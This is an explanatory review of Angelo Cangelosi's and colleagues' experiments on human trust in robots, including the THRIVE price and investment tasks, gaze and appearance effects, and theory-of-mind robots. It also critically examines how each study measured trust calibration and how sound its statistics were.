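# Angelo Cangelosi's research on human trust in robots

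## The research programme, its Air Force funding and how it measures trust

Angelo Cangelosi is a cognitive roboticist and Professor of Machine Learning and Robotics at the University of Manchester. Since about 2014 he and his co-authors have studied when people accept a robot's advice, when they cooperate with a robot and when they ignore it. The work began at the University of Plymouth with US Air Force funding, and by 2018 it had moved with him to Manchester. His doctoral students and colleagues, including Debora Zanatto, Massimiliano Patacchiola and the psychologist Jeremy Goslin, have done much of the work.

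Loughborough University's *Professor Angelo Cangelosi* lists his interests as including developmental robotics, language, trust, and robot companions for health and social care. Researchers in developmental robotics use experiments from child psychology as a guide to building robots that acquire skills in stages, as children do. In *Language Learning, Trust and Theory of Mind*, the slides of a 2020 talk, Cangelosi describes how his group repeated infant word-learning experiments with iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. The robot's learning model then yielded a new prediction that a change of posture, such as standing up, should remove an interference effect when babies learn a word. The slides also treat trust as two problems, a person's trust in a robot and a robot's trust in people or other robots.

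### Trust and calibrated trust

A single definition of trust is hard to find because trust between a lender and a borrower differs from trust between spouses. *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026), a review that Cangelosi co-wrote, uses a broad definition from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995). Trust is the willingness to rely on another agent, the trustee, whose behaviour one does not control. The trustor, which can be a person or a machine, hands over responsibility for a task and accepts the risk of doing so.

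In her Plymouth doctoral thesis, *When Do We Cooperate with Robots?* (2019), Zanatto starts from the same definition and adopts the three qualities that Mayer and colleagues expect a trustor to look for. Ability is skill at the task, benevolence is goodwill towards the trustor, and integrity is keeping to principles that the trustor considers essential. Zanatto concedes that a robot may not have all three, so she reduces them to two expectations: the robot should be competent at the task, and it should orient itself towards the person it works with.

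The definition does not imply that more trust is better. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the robot can do, an idea that Vinanzi and colleagues take from Lee and See's 2004 work on automation. Overtrust means relying on a robot more than its ability warrants, and undertrust means relying on it less. For example, if a home robot mixes up pill boxes every few days, someone who takes the pills it lays out without checking the label overtrusts it. Someone who owns a robot vacuum cleaner that works well but sweeps the floor again after every run undertrusts it.

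Calibration therefore involves both how much the person relies on the robot and how well the robot performs. An experiment that measures only the person's reliance can show whether trust rose or fell, but not whether it moved closer to the robot's ability.

### THRIVE and its funder

Cangelosi's research on trust developed in a project called THRIVE (Trust in Human-Robot Interaction Via Embodiment). A research ethics committee in Bristol gave the pilot experiment a favourable opinion on 11 September 2014. The Health Research Authority's public summary, *THRIVE*, lists Cangelosi as the contact and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, which funds basic research for the US Air Force, as the sponsor. Zanatto held a studentship under the award (FA9550-15-1-0025).

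"Embodiment" covers the robot's voice, its displays of emotion and whether its body looks human. The team also meant to study social mechanisms, such as joint attention (two parties looking at the same thing together) and joint action. It planned to combine developmental models with experiments on people. Zanatto lists three objectives: a framework for understanding and predicting trust between humans and robots, experiments to test the role of social and bodily cues, and a cognitive architecture (the overall design of a robot's control software) that would help a robot build trust.

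Two Plymouth theses supervised by Cangelosi cover much of this work. Zanatto ran experiments with volunteers. Patacchiola programmed the robots for those experiments and, in *A developmental model of trust in humanoid robots* (2018), built a computational model of how children reason about trust. In the word-learning studies, robot and infant faced the same task. The two halves of THRIVE are less closely matched, because Patacchiola modelled children while the volunteers in Zanatto's price experiments were adults aged 18 to 30.

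The team made two predictions in its 2014 summary. People would trust a robot more if it synchronised its gaze with theirs than if it looked around at random or stared at a fixed point. They would also prefer iCub to the Scitos G5, a mobile robot without a humanlike body. Preference is not quite trust, since a person can like a robot and still disregard its advice. When Zanatto later wrote up the pilot, she addressed this by predicting that the humanlike robot would be more credible. She also compared social gaze only with a fixed stare, leaving out the random gaze in the original plan.

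Its Trust and Influence programme shows fairly clearly what the Air Force hoped to learn from such work. According to the programme description that accompanied a 2016 call for proposals, the U.S. Air Force expects autonomous systems to fundamentally change how it operates, and it wants to know how people establish, maintain and repair trust in other agents, human or machine. The description lists four interests under trust in autonomous systems. One of them, how appearance, voice, personality and other social cues affect human trust and system performance, comes very close to THRIVE's plan, though the description does not mention THRIVE. The others are what drives trust, real-time measures of trust, and models of human-machine teams that improve their joint performance. The programme also funds research into basic concepts, including trust calibration.

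The same programme also funds research on persuasion, including how to shape other people's behaviour, attitudes and beliefs. Trust and persuasion are easy to confuse in an experiment. If a robot with a friendlier gaze wins more people over to its opinion, it has influenced them, but whether it has also improved their trust depends on how good the opinion was.

The Air Force continued to fund the research. A second THRIVE study, on an investment game, received a favourable ethics opinion in May 2016, and a follow-on project, THRIVE++, received one in May 2018. Cangelosi was by then at Manchester, and the same Air Force office was the sponsor. THRIVE++ added theory of mind, the ability to attribute to others beliefs and intentions that differ from one's own. The project was to test how people respond to robots with increasing degrees of this ability, according to the Health Research Authority's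 *THRIVE++*. A FindAPhD advertisement for a doctoral place on the project describes its modelling work, on a robot that learns step by step to read intentions and to tell reliable partners from unreliable ones. British public funding came later with EN-TRUST, which Cangelosi led from November 2020 to April 2024, according to the University of Manchester's *EN-TRUST* page.

### The price task

In the first experiments, a robot gave advice that a person was free to accept or reject. The team adapted the task from Rau, Li and Li (2009), whose participants judged the prices of products pictured on a computer screen. THRIVE replaced the pictures with real objects on a table.

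*Generalisation of Anthropomorphic Stereotype*, a 2019 paper by Zanatto, Patacchiola and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the procedure. The person and the robot sit facing each other across the table, at the same height. They start with a practice round in which their roles are reversed. The person describes objects and offers two prices for each, the robot picks a price, and the person, who has an answer sheet, tells the robot whether it was right. Then the main task starts, and each trial goes as follows.

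1. An experimenter puts an object on the table.
2. The robot describes it briefly and names two prices.
3. The person picks one of the prices.
4. The robot either nods and says "I agree with you", or shakes its head and says "I do not agree".
5. If the robot has disagreed, it asks "Do you want to change your choice?", and the person keeps the first price or switches to the other.

Each person completes 22 such trials with each robot. To choose the objects, the team asked 20 people to price 80 common household items and kept 44 items. Estimates varied widely for half of these (a standard deviation of 4.61), so their prices were uncertain. For the other half, the estimates were close together (a standard deviation of 0.69), which suggests that most people know what those items cost. Each robot had 11 objects of each kind.

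The result of interest is the change rate, the share of the robot's disagreements after which the person switches to its choice:

change rate = switches ÷ disagreements

If the robot disagrees with someone on 8 of the 22 objects and the person switches to the robot's answer 3 times, the change rate is 3 ÷ 8 = 0.375. The other 14 trials do not count because the person and the robot already agreed. The rate ranges from 0, if the person never switches, to 1, if the person switches every time. With only 8 disagreements, a single switch moves the rate by 0.125, so one person's score is coarse and the experiments depend on group averages.

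Zanatto argues for this kind of measure because most earlier research on cooperation with robots relied on questionnaires and interviews, which collect the opinions people are ready to state but miss spontaneous behaviour. The change rate records what people do when a robot contradicts them. The team used questionnaires as a secondary measure.

### What a higher change rate means

In the price task, the robot agrees or disagrees according to a script that is the same for every participant. Its responses do not depend on what the items actually cost or which price the participant picks. For example, if the script calls for disagreement over a kettle and the two prices are £15 and £25, the robot will disagree whichever price the participant chooses.

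A common script prevents two problems. If a robot answered on the merits, people who guessed badly would meet more disagreement than people who guessed well, and one robot might persuade more people to switch than another merely by being right more often. Each robot had its own set of objects, but Zanatto and colleagues checked that the sets did not differ significantly in how much people's price estimates varied. A reliable difference in change rate between two robots, or between two kinds of gaze, is therefore good evidence that the robot's looks or behaviour made people more willing to go along with it.

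The drawback of this control is that the change rate does not depend on accuracy. Suppose that one of the two prices for each object is the true one, and that the person in the earlier example, with 8 disagreements and 3 switches, first chose correctly for 5 of the 8. If all 3 switches replace a wrong price, the person ends with 8 right answers. If all 3 replace a right price, the person ends with 2. The change rate is 0.375 in both cases. A higher change rate therefore shows more compliance with the robot, but not whether the robot deserved the trust. The Air Force asked how social cues affect both trust and system performance, and the change rate measures only trust.

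The measure fits the definition of trust only loosely. Trust involves accepting a risk, but the published procedure mentions no reward for a right price or penalty for a wrong one. People may also switch for reasons that have little to do with reliance, such as already being unsure or feeling that it would be impolite to refuse twice. Every robot asks the same question after a disagreement, so these motives should partly cancel out when robots are compared, though not entirely if people feel ruder refusing a robot with a face.

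The two kinds of object could have helped separate sensible changes of answer from deference. Giving way may be sensible when the price is uncertain, since a second opinion could be worth having, but it looks more like deference when everyone knows the price. Zanatto and colleagues' statistical model of the change rate includes terms for the robot, the order in which people met the two robots and the gaze, but not for how well known the price was. The published effects therefore mix the two kinds of switch.

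The investment game, the programme's other main measure, comes closer to the definition of trust. The Health Research Authority's *THRIVE Robot Investment Game Experiments* describes a game in which a person decides how much money to invest with a robot, and the amount is the main measure of trust. The person has to judge what the robot will do with the money, so its benevolence matters as well as its ability. The experimenters can also make the robot generous or mean, so they can compare a person's trust with how the robot behaves. Continuing to invest with a mean robot is a mistake that shows up in the returns.

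## How a robot's looks, gaze, generosity and mistakes affect people

Zanatto, Patacchiola, Goslin and Cangelosi published THRIVE's pilot experiment in 2016 as *Priming Anthropomorphism*. They used the price task to compare iCub with the wheeled Scitos G5, and social gaze with a fixed stare at the object. They also wanted to know whether a good impression of one robot carries over to the next. Of the 30 volunteers, 15 played only with the Scitos. The other 15 played with iCub and then immediately repeated the task with the Scitos.

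### iCub and the Scitos G5

People who met only the Scitos gave way to it in about 11% of disagreements, a change rate of 0.11. The rate for iCub was 0.198, and the Scitos reached 0.221 with people who had just played with iCub. Zanatto later reanalysed the data and found that both higher rates differed reliably from the rate for the Scitos alone, but not from each other. The two robots had the same voice, so voice does not explain the gap. Social gaze raised the change rate for iCub but made no difference for the Scitos, even among people who had already met iCub.

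The comparison of iCub with the Scitos alone is fairly sound, because each was the first robot its group met. The carry-over result is weaker, because people who met the Scitos second had already done 22 trials. They knew the task, were used to a robot contradicting them and had repeatedly heard it ask whether they wanted to change their choice. Any of this might have made them more willing to change it, and 22 trials with another wheeled robot might have had the same effect as 22 with iCub. The pilot had no group that could rule this out.

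### NAO and Baxter

In their 2019 experiment, Zanatto and colleagues dealt with the practice problem. Thirty people, 25 of them women, played with both NAO, a humanoid robot 57 cm tall, and Baxter, an industrial robot with two arms and a simple animated face. Half met NAO first and half met Baxter first. If practice alone makes people more willing to switch, they should switch more with whichever robot they meet second.

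Baxter's change rate was higher when it came after NAO than when it came first (p = 0.010, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no true difference), while NAO's was lower when it came after Baxter (p = 0.047). When each robot came first, people gave way to NAO more often than to Baxter (p = 0.003). Across both orders, the two robots' change rates did not differ reliably.

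Zanatto and colleagues explain the pattern as a stereotype. Most people know little about robots, so they form a view of robots in general from the first one they meet and apply it to the next. People who start with NAO treat Baxter as somewhat humanlike, while those who start with Baxter treat NAO as more of a machine. The questionnaires support only the first effect. Baxter got higher ratings for likeability, human likeness and seeming alive when it came after NAO, but NAO's ratings were no lower when it came after Baxter, even though people followed its advice less.

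The three differences are also not fully independent, because they all compare the same two groups of 15 people. People who started with NAO switched more often than people who started with Baxter, whichever robot they were facing. A stereotype could explain this, but so could habit, since someone who gives way to the first robot a few times may keep doing so. It could also be chance, if more people who give way easily were assigned to start with NAO. The statistical tests account for chance, but the evidence that NAO had less influence when it came second is only just significant.

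Social gaze again helped only the humanlike robot, NAO, and this time only when people met it first (p = 0.001). THRIVE had predicted that gaze would build trust in general. Zanatto and colleagues conclude instead that it works only once people see a robot as humanlike. This conclusion fits both experiments, but the new evidence for it comes from the 15 people who met NAO first.

Zanatto calculated that 25 people would be enough to detect an effect as large as the pilot's. But small pilots often overstate effects, and the pilot figure she used measures how well the whole statistical model fitted the data, not how much order or gaze mattered. Detecting a gaze effect that depends on both the robot and the order would require a much larger sample.

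She also points out that neither humanlike robot looked like an authority on prices. iCub resembles a four-year-old child, and people may have seen NAO as a toy. She recommends repeating the work with a more adult-looking robot and with a human as the first partner.

After each experiment, the team suggested that older people might more readily accept a home-help robot that does not look human if they met a humanlike one first. Robots that help at home often need a shape that suits the work, and people may be slow to accept a machine that does not look human. No one in either experiment was over 30, so it is unclear whether older people would react in the same way. It is also unclear how long the effect would last, because in the pilot the second robot followed straight after the first.

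More seriously, the introduction would make the second robot more persuasive without making it more accurate, so the suggestion makes sense only for a robot that has already proved reliable.

### Investing with a generous or a mean robot

Zanatto's thesis describes a first version of the investment game, in which 122 people each played with NAO robots, one at a time. In every round, the person received 10 units of play money and could invest any amount of it with the robot. The investment was tripled, and the robot returned a share. A generous robot returned 50% to 80% of the tripled sum, or 1.5 to 2.4 units for each unit invested. A mean robot returned 0% to 30%, or at most 0.9 units for each unit invested. A person would therefore earn the most by investing everything with the generous robot and nothing with the mean one.

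The team also varied how human the robot seemed, through its voice, gaze and pointing. Zanatto, Patacchiola and colleagues (2019) report in *Investigating cooperation with robotic peers* that people invested more in the humanlike version when the robot was mean, and more in the machinelike version when it was generous. In both cases, humanlike behaviour moved people away from the choice that paid best, adding to overtrust in the mean robot and undertrust in the generous one.

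The new experiment in the same paper used one robot to pay the players and another to seem human. Each of 96 people sat facing a NAO partner, while a second NAO, the banker, sat silent and still in a corner. Both players started each round with 10 units and kept whatever they did not invest. Suppose the person first invests 3 and the partner 6. The partner then lowers its investment to 5, and the person, after seeing this, raises theirs to 4. The game triples the total, 3 × (4 + 5) = 27, and the banker returns 30% of it, or 8.1. The game then deducts the gap between the two investments, 1 unit, and splits the remaining 7.1 equally, so each player gets 3.55. With the 6 units they kept, the person ends the round with 9.55, slightly less than at the start. If the banker had returned 60%, the person would have ended with 13.6.

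Each volunteer had either a generous or a mean banker, with the same percentages as before. The partner either stayed silent and still or acted like a human, looking at the volunteer, pointing at the screen and talking through the round. Every volunteer played 20 rounds with a collaborative partner, which moved its investment towards theirs, and 20 with a partner that kept roughly to its first choice.

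Zanatto and colleagues measured cooperation as the share of rounds in which the person moved towards the partner's final investment, or kept their own figure when the partner had matched it exactly. They dropped 17% of rounds, mostly because the partner's scripted move would have given the wrong impression of its strategy or started too close to the person's figure.

People cooperated slightly more with the collaborative partner (0.48) than with the fixed one (0.44). The scoring may explain part of this small difference, because only the collaborative partner could arrive at the person's own figure. The effect of humanlike behaviour was larger, and it reversed with the banker:

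| Banker and rounds | Mute partner | Humanlike partner |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, all rounds | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Generous, collaborative partner only | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Mean, all rounds | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Mean, collaborative partner only | 0.36 | 0.55 |

With the fixed partner, humanlike behaviour made no reliable difference under either banker.

In the questionnaires, people rated the humanlike partner higher for trust and credibility whichever banker they had. People with the generous banker therefore expressed more trust in the kind of partner they cooperated with less. The humanlike partner also scored higher for seeming alive, but not for human likeness, so perhaps its movement and talk mattered more than any resemblance to a person.

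Zanatto and colleagues' main explanation is that people expect a machine to serve their interests, so while the banker pays well, they are content with a partner that also behaves like a machine. A stingy banker violates that expectation, and people then find it easier to rely on a partner that seems more human.

The paper also considers a different motive for each banker. Under a mean banker, people may cooperate at their own expense to reduce the partner's loss, and may do so more readily for a robot that resembles them. In the worked round, for instance, a person who had stayed at 3 would have ended with 9.6 instead of 9.55. Under a generous banker, both players do best if both invest everything, so people may refuse to lower their investment to match the partner's because they want to show it the better strategy, which would be pointless with a robot that only follows a program.

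Sending such a signal costs money. Suppose the partner settles on 5 and the banker returns 60%. Someone who matches the partner ends the round with 14 units, while someone who holds out at 8 ends with 12.2. If the partner came up to 8 as well, each would end with 16.4. Someone who holds out therefore gives up 1.8 units now in the hope of changing what the partner does later. In line with this explanation, people under the generous banker invested more in the rounds in which they did not cooperate.

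If people were signalling, they cooperated less with the humanlike partner because they were confident it could learn, not because they distrusted it. The cooperation score cannot distinguish between these two explanations. The stakes were also small, since 30 units were worth 10p, and a gesture towards a robot is easier to make when it costs a penny or less.

### Children who lose and regain trust

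The robot in the price task never built up a record of right and wrong answers. In *Shall I Trust You?*, Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues (2020) gave children a partner that built up a good record and then made mistakes. Cangelosi helped design the study and lent the NAO robot. The 94 children came from a preschool and a primary school in Milan: 22 were aged 3, 24 were aged 5, 25 were aged 7 and 23 were aged 9.

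In the game, an experimenter hid a doll under one of two boxes, behind a board. The partner, either an adult or NAO, guessed first and the child guessed next. The researchers decided in advance where the doll would be. At first the partner was always right, and the phase ended once the child copied its guess three times in a row. The partner then became unreliable until the child went against it three times in a row. Finally it became reliable again, and the researchers measured how long the child took to start copying it again. Each phase had at most 10 trials and gave a trust score from 0 to 8. The children played once with the adult and once with NAO, on different days.

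Overall, the children trusted the robot about as much as the adult. Their scores were lowest in the final phase, 1.19 points below the first, so they were slower to trust a partner again after it had failed them. The 3-year-olds were the most trusting, scoring 2.64 points more than the 9-year-olds. As with the adults, the children's behaviour did not match their stated opinions. Even the 3-year-olds said the robot perceived and knew less than the human, yet they followed both to a similar extent.

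Di Dio and colleagues found a difference between the partners only when they adjusted the scores for theory of mind, which they tested with false-belief stories. In these stories, a child has to say where someone will look for an object that was moved while that person was away. After the adjustment, the 3-year-olds trusted the human more by 1.04 points, and the 7-year-olds trusted the robot more by 1.33.

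Both results are uncertain. The standard error for the 3-year-olds is 0.67, which is too large for the significance the paper reports, and the abstract mentions only "a trend". Nearly all the 7- and 9-year-olds passed the basic test, so there was almost no variation within those ages to adjust for.

Children who did better on the false-belief stories tended to trust both partners less. Di Dio and colleagues argue that these children realised the partner had not seen where the doll went and was only guessing. This is plausible, but age could also explain much of the link, since the youngest children both trusted most and failed the stories most often. When the 3- and 5-year-olds were analysed separately, only one of 12 correlations with the basic test was significant.

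The study's claims about attachment, a child's bond with its caregivers, are more doubtful. Di Dio and colleagues report that securely attached 3-year-olds trusted the human more, and they suggest that a robot could be a steadier partner for children whose relationships have been fragile. But only nine of the 120 correlations they list between attachment and trust are significant, and chance alone would produce about six. They also did not recruit children with known social or relationship difficulties.

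### Errors by an expressive robot

Other researchers, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), tested how adults react when a robot's behaviour gets worse in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, funded by a separate US Air Force grant. They used Pepper, the humanoid robot that Cangelosi's group also used in a 2020 price task. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, fifty men talked with a Pepper that a hidden person controlled. For half of them, the robot gestured, nodded and made eye contact. For the others, it said the same words without moving.

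Each man had two conversations without errors and then one in which Pepper interrupted, went off topic and gave illogical reasons. In each conversation he chose a survival item for a desert island and ranked five paintings. Pepper argued for a different item and criticised the ranking, and the researchers recorded how often the man changed his mind. Once the errors began, Pepper's influence on these decisions fell by more than half. The men's reported trust in both versions of the robot also fell sharply.

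It is less certain that an expressive robot loses more trust when it makes errors. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and further when the robot was expressive. The researchers' own article, *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), makes a weaker claim. Errors reduced trust and influence with both versions of the robot, and expressiveness changed how people's brains responded.

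With the expressive robot, errors raised activity in brain regions that people use to reason about other minds. Men with more oxytocin, a hormone better known for its role in social bonding, trusted the robot less and followed its advice less often. Topoglu and colleagues interpret the hormone as a sign of vigilance. They propose a chain from brain activity through oxytocin and trust to behaviour, but it comes from exploratory analyses. The errors always came last in the main procedure, after a long session, so tiredness could have contributed. Further analyses that varied the order only weakly supported the hormone pattern.

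## Robots that show they understand what people believe

Di Dio and colleagues tested children with false-belief stories. Cangelosi's group also gave robots this kind of test, to find out whether people trust a robot more after seeing it pass.

The classic version is the Sally-Anne test, which the psychologists Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith published in 1985. A child watches two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a ball in her basket and leaves the room, and while she is away Anne moves the ball to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look for the ball when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the ball move. Young children often say the box, because they answer from their own knowledge of where the ball is.

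Passing the test requires theory of mind, because the child has to track both where the ball is and where Sally thinks it is. A robot that could do this would notice when someone is acting on outdated information. *Can You Handle The Truth?* (Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cook who reaches for the salt instead of the sugar, unaware that a flatmate has moved the containers. A robot that tracks only the containers can locate the salt, but it must also track what the cook believes to recognise that the cook needs a warning.

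A robot can also pass a theory of mind test by reciting the right answer from a script, so the earlier experiments tested how people respond to the appearance of theory of mind. The two studies from 2025 used models that estimate what a person believes.

### Passing or failing before the price task

The Health Research Authority's summary of THRIVE++ lists the price task and the investment game as the project's two methods. Mou, Ruocco and colleagues used the price task in an experiment they first presented in 2020 and reported in *When Would You Trust a Robot?* (2021). They recruited 32 students and staff at the University of Manchester and excluded three who did not follow the procedure.

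Each person first watched one of two videos of Pepper. In both, a woman called Anne puts a cube under a green cup and leaves, and a man called Sam moves it under a blue cup. Sam then asks Pepper where Anne will look. In one video Pepper chooses the green cup, because Anne did not see the move. In the other it chooses the blue cup, because the cube is there. In *Perception of Social Intelligence in Robots Performing False-Belief Tasks*, Sturgeon, Palmer and colleagues had already shown 60 people online a NAO robot passing or failing the test, but they studied how socially intelligent and alive the robot seemed.

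The participants then met Pepper in person, watched it price six objects and chose prices for 16 more. Pepper disagreed with everyone about the same eight objects. People who had seen it pass changed their choices on about 3.6 of those eight on average (a rate of 0.45), compared with about 2.5 (0.31) for those who had seen it fail.

Mou and colleagues conclude that people trust a robot more if it has a higher level of theory of mind, but their evidence is weak. They report t(27) = 1.73 and p = 0.047, which is the p-value for a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test gives about 0.095, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A one-tailed test is defensible because they predicted the direction, but they assumed a two-tailed test when they calculated their sample size. That calculation also suggested that 27 people would be enough. They would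 have needed about 76 for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they found.

The questionnaire results are inconclusive. Trust ratings were almost identical in the two groups. Mou and colleagues report that people who saw Pepper pass found it more credible, more humanlike and safer, but the published figures are inconsistent. The credibility ratings differ by about 0.15 standard deviations, which for 29 people gives a t value of about 0.4, but the paper reports 3.1. It also reports a t value of −3.9 for likeability as non-significant and one of 1.9 for human likeness as significant.

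Even if the difference in change rate is real, it has more than one explanation. No group watched a neutral video, so passing may have raised trust or failing may have lowered it. Failing also meant getting an easy question wrong, so people may have decided that Pepper makes mistakes in general. A video in which Pepper failed at arithmetic would help to show whether people were reacting to a poor grasp of beliefs or to general incompetence. Knowing where Anne will look has little to do with knowing what a cereal bowl costs, so the extra switches would mean that people trusted Pepper to have an ability they had not seen.

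### An investment game and a maze

Ruocco, Mou and colleagues used the investment game in *Theory of mind improves human's trust in an iterative human-robot game* (2021). Participants saw how a robot did on the Sally-Anne test and then invested coins in it over several rounds. According to Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues (2025), in *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?*, people on average invested more in the robot with the more advanced theory of mind, but trust did not differ significantly across the rounds.

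A larger investment is an improvement only if the robot pays back well. The Sally-Anne test is a poor predictor of whether it will, since an agent that understands other people's beliefs can use that skill to help or cheat them.

*Exploring Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Romeo, McKenna and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to the question of calibration. In this online study, people worked through a maze with a robot that had one of three personas: a neutral one, one that explained its reasoning in technical terms, and one that imitated theory of mind. A maze suits this subject because each partner can have information that the other lacks. In a related experiment, *The Role of Visual Perspective Taking in Human-Robot Collaboration*, the person sees the maze from above while a small robot sees it from the inside.

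Romeo and colleagues credit the imitation of theory of mind with making people's decisions and trust more appropriate to the robot's competence. Transparency is how clearly a person understands a robot's intentions, abilities and actions, and the technical persona represents an obvious way to try to increase it, by explaining how the robot reasons. Their conclusion suggests that a useful explanation has to start from what the listener knows or assumes, as well as from how the robot works.

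Hellou and colleagues describe the same result differently, saying that participants found the robot with theory of mind more reliable. Both descriptions can be true, but a higher rating is appropriate only if the robot was reliable enough to justify it. Angelopoulos and colleagues also note that the researchers simulated the robot's theory of mind with the Wizard of Oz technique, in which a hidden person controls the robot. The study therefore tested a style of communication, and a robot working without a hidden operator might misjudge what its partner believes.

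### Correcting a person's false belief

The experiment by Hellou and colleagues put the participant in Sally's position. At the University of Manchester, 98 people each drew a slip showing three colours in a certain order, which Pepper had to work out with their help. They watched a red, a green and a blue ball go into three boxes, then left the room to fill in a questionnaire. While they were out, the experimenter swapped two of the balls.

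Suppose the balls start in the order red, green, blue, the experimenter swaps red and green, and the slip says green, blue, red. The person comes back and asks for the green ball. Pepper points to the left box, where the green ball now is. The person remembers the red ball going in there and disagrees.

Pepper explained to the 50 people in one group that they were mistaken about the ball, and they could accept or reject the correction. It followed the instructions of the 48 people in the other group. In this example, anyone who sticks to the original layout ends up with red, blue, green.

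To correct someone, Pepper has to keep its own record of the boxes separate from the person's. Hellou and colleagues did this with a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by probabilities. The program enters what it knows and calculates how likely each value of the other variables is. The network has seven variables:

- the actual order of the balls
- the order the person believes in
- the ball the person asks for
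- Pepper's previous gesture
- Pepper's next action, which is to point to one of the boxes or correct the person
- the person's reply, yes or no
- the person's belief after the exchange

Three balls can go into three boxes in six ways, so the variables for the actual order and for the person's beliefs have six possible values each. Each variable depends directly only on its "parents", the variables with arrows leading to it. The probability of any full combination of values is therefore a product of smaller terms:

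P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

In the example, the person believes the order is red, green, blue, but the actual order is green, red, blue. The mismatch affects the ball the person wants, so in the correcting condition the network selects a correction. It then uses the person's reply to help estimate whether they have changed their mind. Hellou and colleagues set the network's probabilities by training it on simulated data that covered every situation Pepper might meet. The inference was fairly easy because everyone had watched the balls go in and Pepper could start from a known belief.

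Hellou and colleagues expected people to trust the correcting robot more. But they found no significant difference in trust in its performance (p = 0.436), trust in its moral qualities (p = 0.753), or its perceived warmth or competence. Only 8 of the 50 people accepted the correction, although it was right.

The low acceptance rate may partly explain why the trust ratings did not differ. Most people in the correcting group rejected the robot's help and ended with the same kind of wrong answer as people whose robot never offered any. The sample was also too small for the effect Hellou and colleagues aimed to detect, which was d = 0.25, or a quarter of a standard deviation. Detecting an effect of that size with 80% power takes about 500 people across two groups. With 98 people, they could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.57 or larger.

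The eight people who accepted the correction rated the robot 1.75 points higher on moral trust than the 42 who rejected it. Hellou and colleagues suggest that a successful correction may increase moral trust. But the eight chose to accept the correction, so they may have been more trusting to begin with. They also filled in the questionnaire after the robot had announced the final sequence, when they could see that its advice had worked.

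### Undertrust or reasonable caution

The 42 people who rejected Pepper's correction undertrusted the robot, given what it could do. Pepper had information they lacked about where the balls were, and they got the answer wrong because they ignored it.

Their caution looks more reasonable given the evidence they had. They had seen the balls go into the boxes and had only just met Pepper, which had not yet shown that it could keep track of anything. Some said they were "surprised and suspicious" when it contradicted them, and others trusted the experimenter more. Several wanted a fuller explanation of what might have happened. After one participant's comment, Hellou and colleagues proposed that Pepper should say it saw the experimenter swap the balls during the questionnaire. People would then have a reason to believe the correction, instead of having to take the robot's word over their own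 memory.

People who accepted the correction often cited society's trust in technology and the precision of machines. Someone who reasons this way might also accept a wrong correction, so accepting this one did not necessarily show better judgment.

The obvious response to such a disagreement is to look in the box. One participant opened the boxes early, and Hellou and colleagues had to exclude that person because the experiment depended on the balls staying hidden. Similarly, the cook in the kitchen example can taste the sugar. A low acceptance rate matters less when people can check for themselves, provided the robot's warning prompts them to do so.

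Unlike the price task, the experiment can test calibration, because accepting the correction leads to the right answer and rejecting it leads to a wrong one. But the correcting Pepper was always right, so the experiment can detect only undertrust. Someone who believes everything a robot says would get a perfect result. Detecting overtrust would require a Pepper that sometimes reported a swap that had not happened.

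### Making a robot's behaviour easier to follow

Angelopoulos and the same five colleagues built a more ambitious model that estimates a person's beliefs and desires. The task is to tidy a simulated room. The person sees where a ball and a teddy bear are, then fog hides the room and the toys change places. The person then tells the robot which toy to collect first.

The model starts from Bayes' rule. If B is the person's belief, D their desire, A the robot's action and O what the person observes, then

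P(B, D | A, O) = P(A, O | B, D) × P(B, D) ÷ P(A, O)

The model starts with an initial estimate of what the person believes and wants, then gives more weight to the combinations of beliefs and desires that best explain what has happened. The robot learns its plans for each desire through reinforcement learning, or trial and reward. To keep the task manageable, the model splits it into collecting and delivering each toy.

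Suppose a person wants the ball but sends the robot to the place where the teddy bear now is. The robot reports that someone seems to have moved the toys and asks whether to pick up the toy there or try the other place. The person's reply is evidence about whether they believed the report. To use invented numbers, the robot might start with a 50% estimate that the person believed it. Someone who believed the report would send the robot to the other place 90% of the time, and someone who did not would do so 20% of the time. If the person sends it to the other place, the estimate rises to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. If they tell it to pick up the toy anyway, the model infers that they still expect a ball, until they see the robot holding a teddy bear.

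Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the model on both cases in simulation, and its estimates changed correctly. They did not compare these estimates with what real people believed.

Their online study instead tested how 110 people perceived four versions of the robot. The versions considered both the person's belief and their choice of toy, only the belief, only the choice, or neither. Both versions that considered the belief told the person about the swap. The version that considered only the choice said it was picking up the object the person had suggested, even though that was now the wrong toy.

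The researchers measured transparency by asking people how well they understood what the robot was doing, how well they could predict its next move and whether it behaved as they expected. The two versions that considered beliefs each scored higher than the other two. People who found the robot more transparent also tended to credit it with more theory of mind (a correlation of 0.61).

These results support telling people about changes they have missed. They are weaker evidence for modelling beliefs, because a simple robot that always announced the swap might have scored just as well. Modelling beliefs would be most useful if it let a robot announce changes only to people who had missed them. The study did not test this, because everyone in it had missed the swap. Nobody asked participants afterwards where the toys were, so the claim that the robot reduced false beliefs rests on ratings of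 how much it helped people understand the change.

The version of the robot that considered both belief and choice scored highest for transparency, but the version that considered belief alone scored highest for trust. The team had expected the most transparent robot to be the most trusted. Only the version that considered belief alone was trusted significantly more than the version that ignored both, on performance trust (p = 0.014) and moral trust (p = 0.006). The performance trust result would not remain significant after a standard correction for the six pairwise comparisons among the four versions.

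This does not necessarily count against transparency. A person who understands a robot well may discover its limits, so a transparent robot should be trusted more only when it deserves more trust. Testing this would require robots that differ in ability.

### Higher ratings for a robot that makes mistakes

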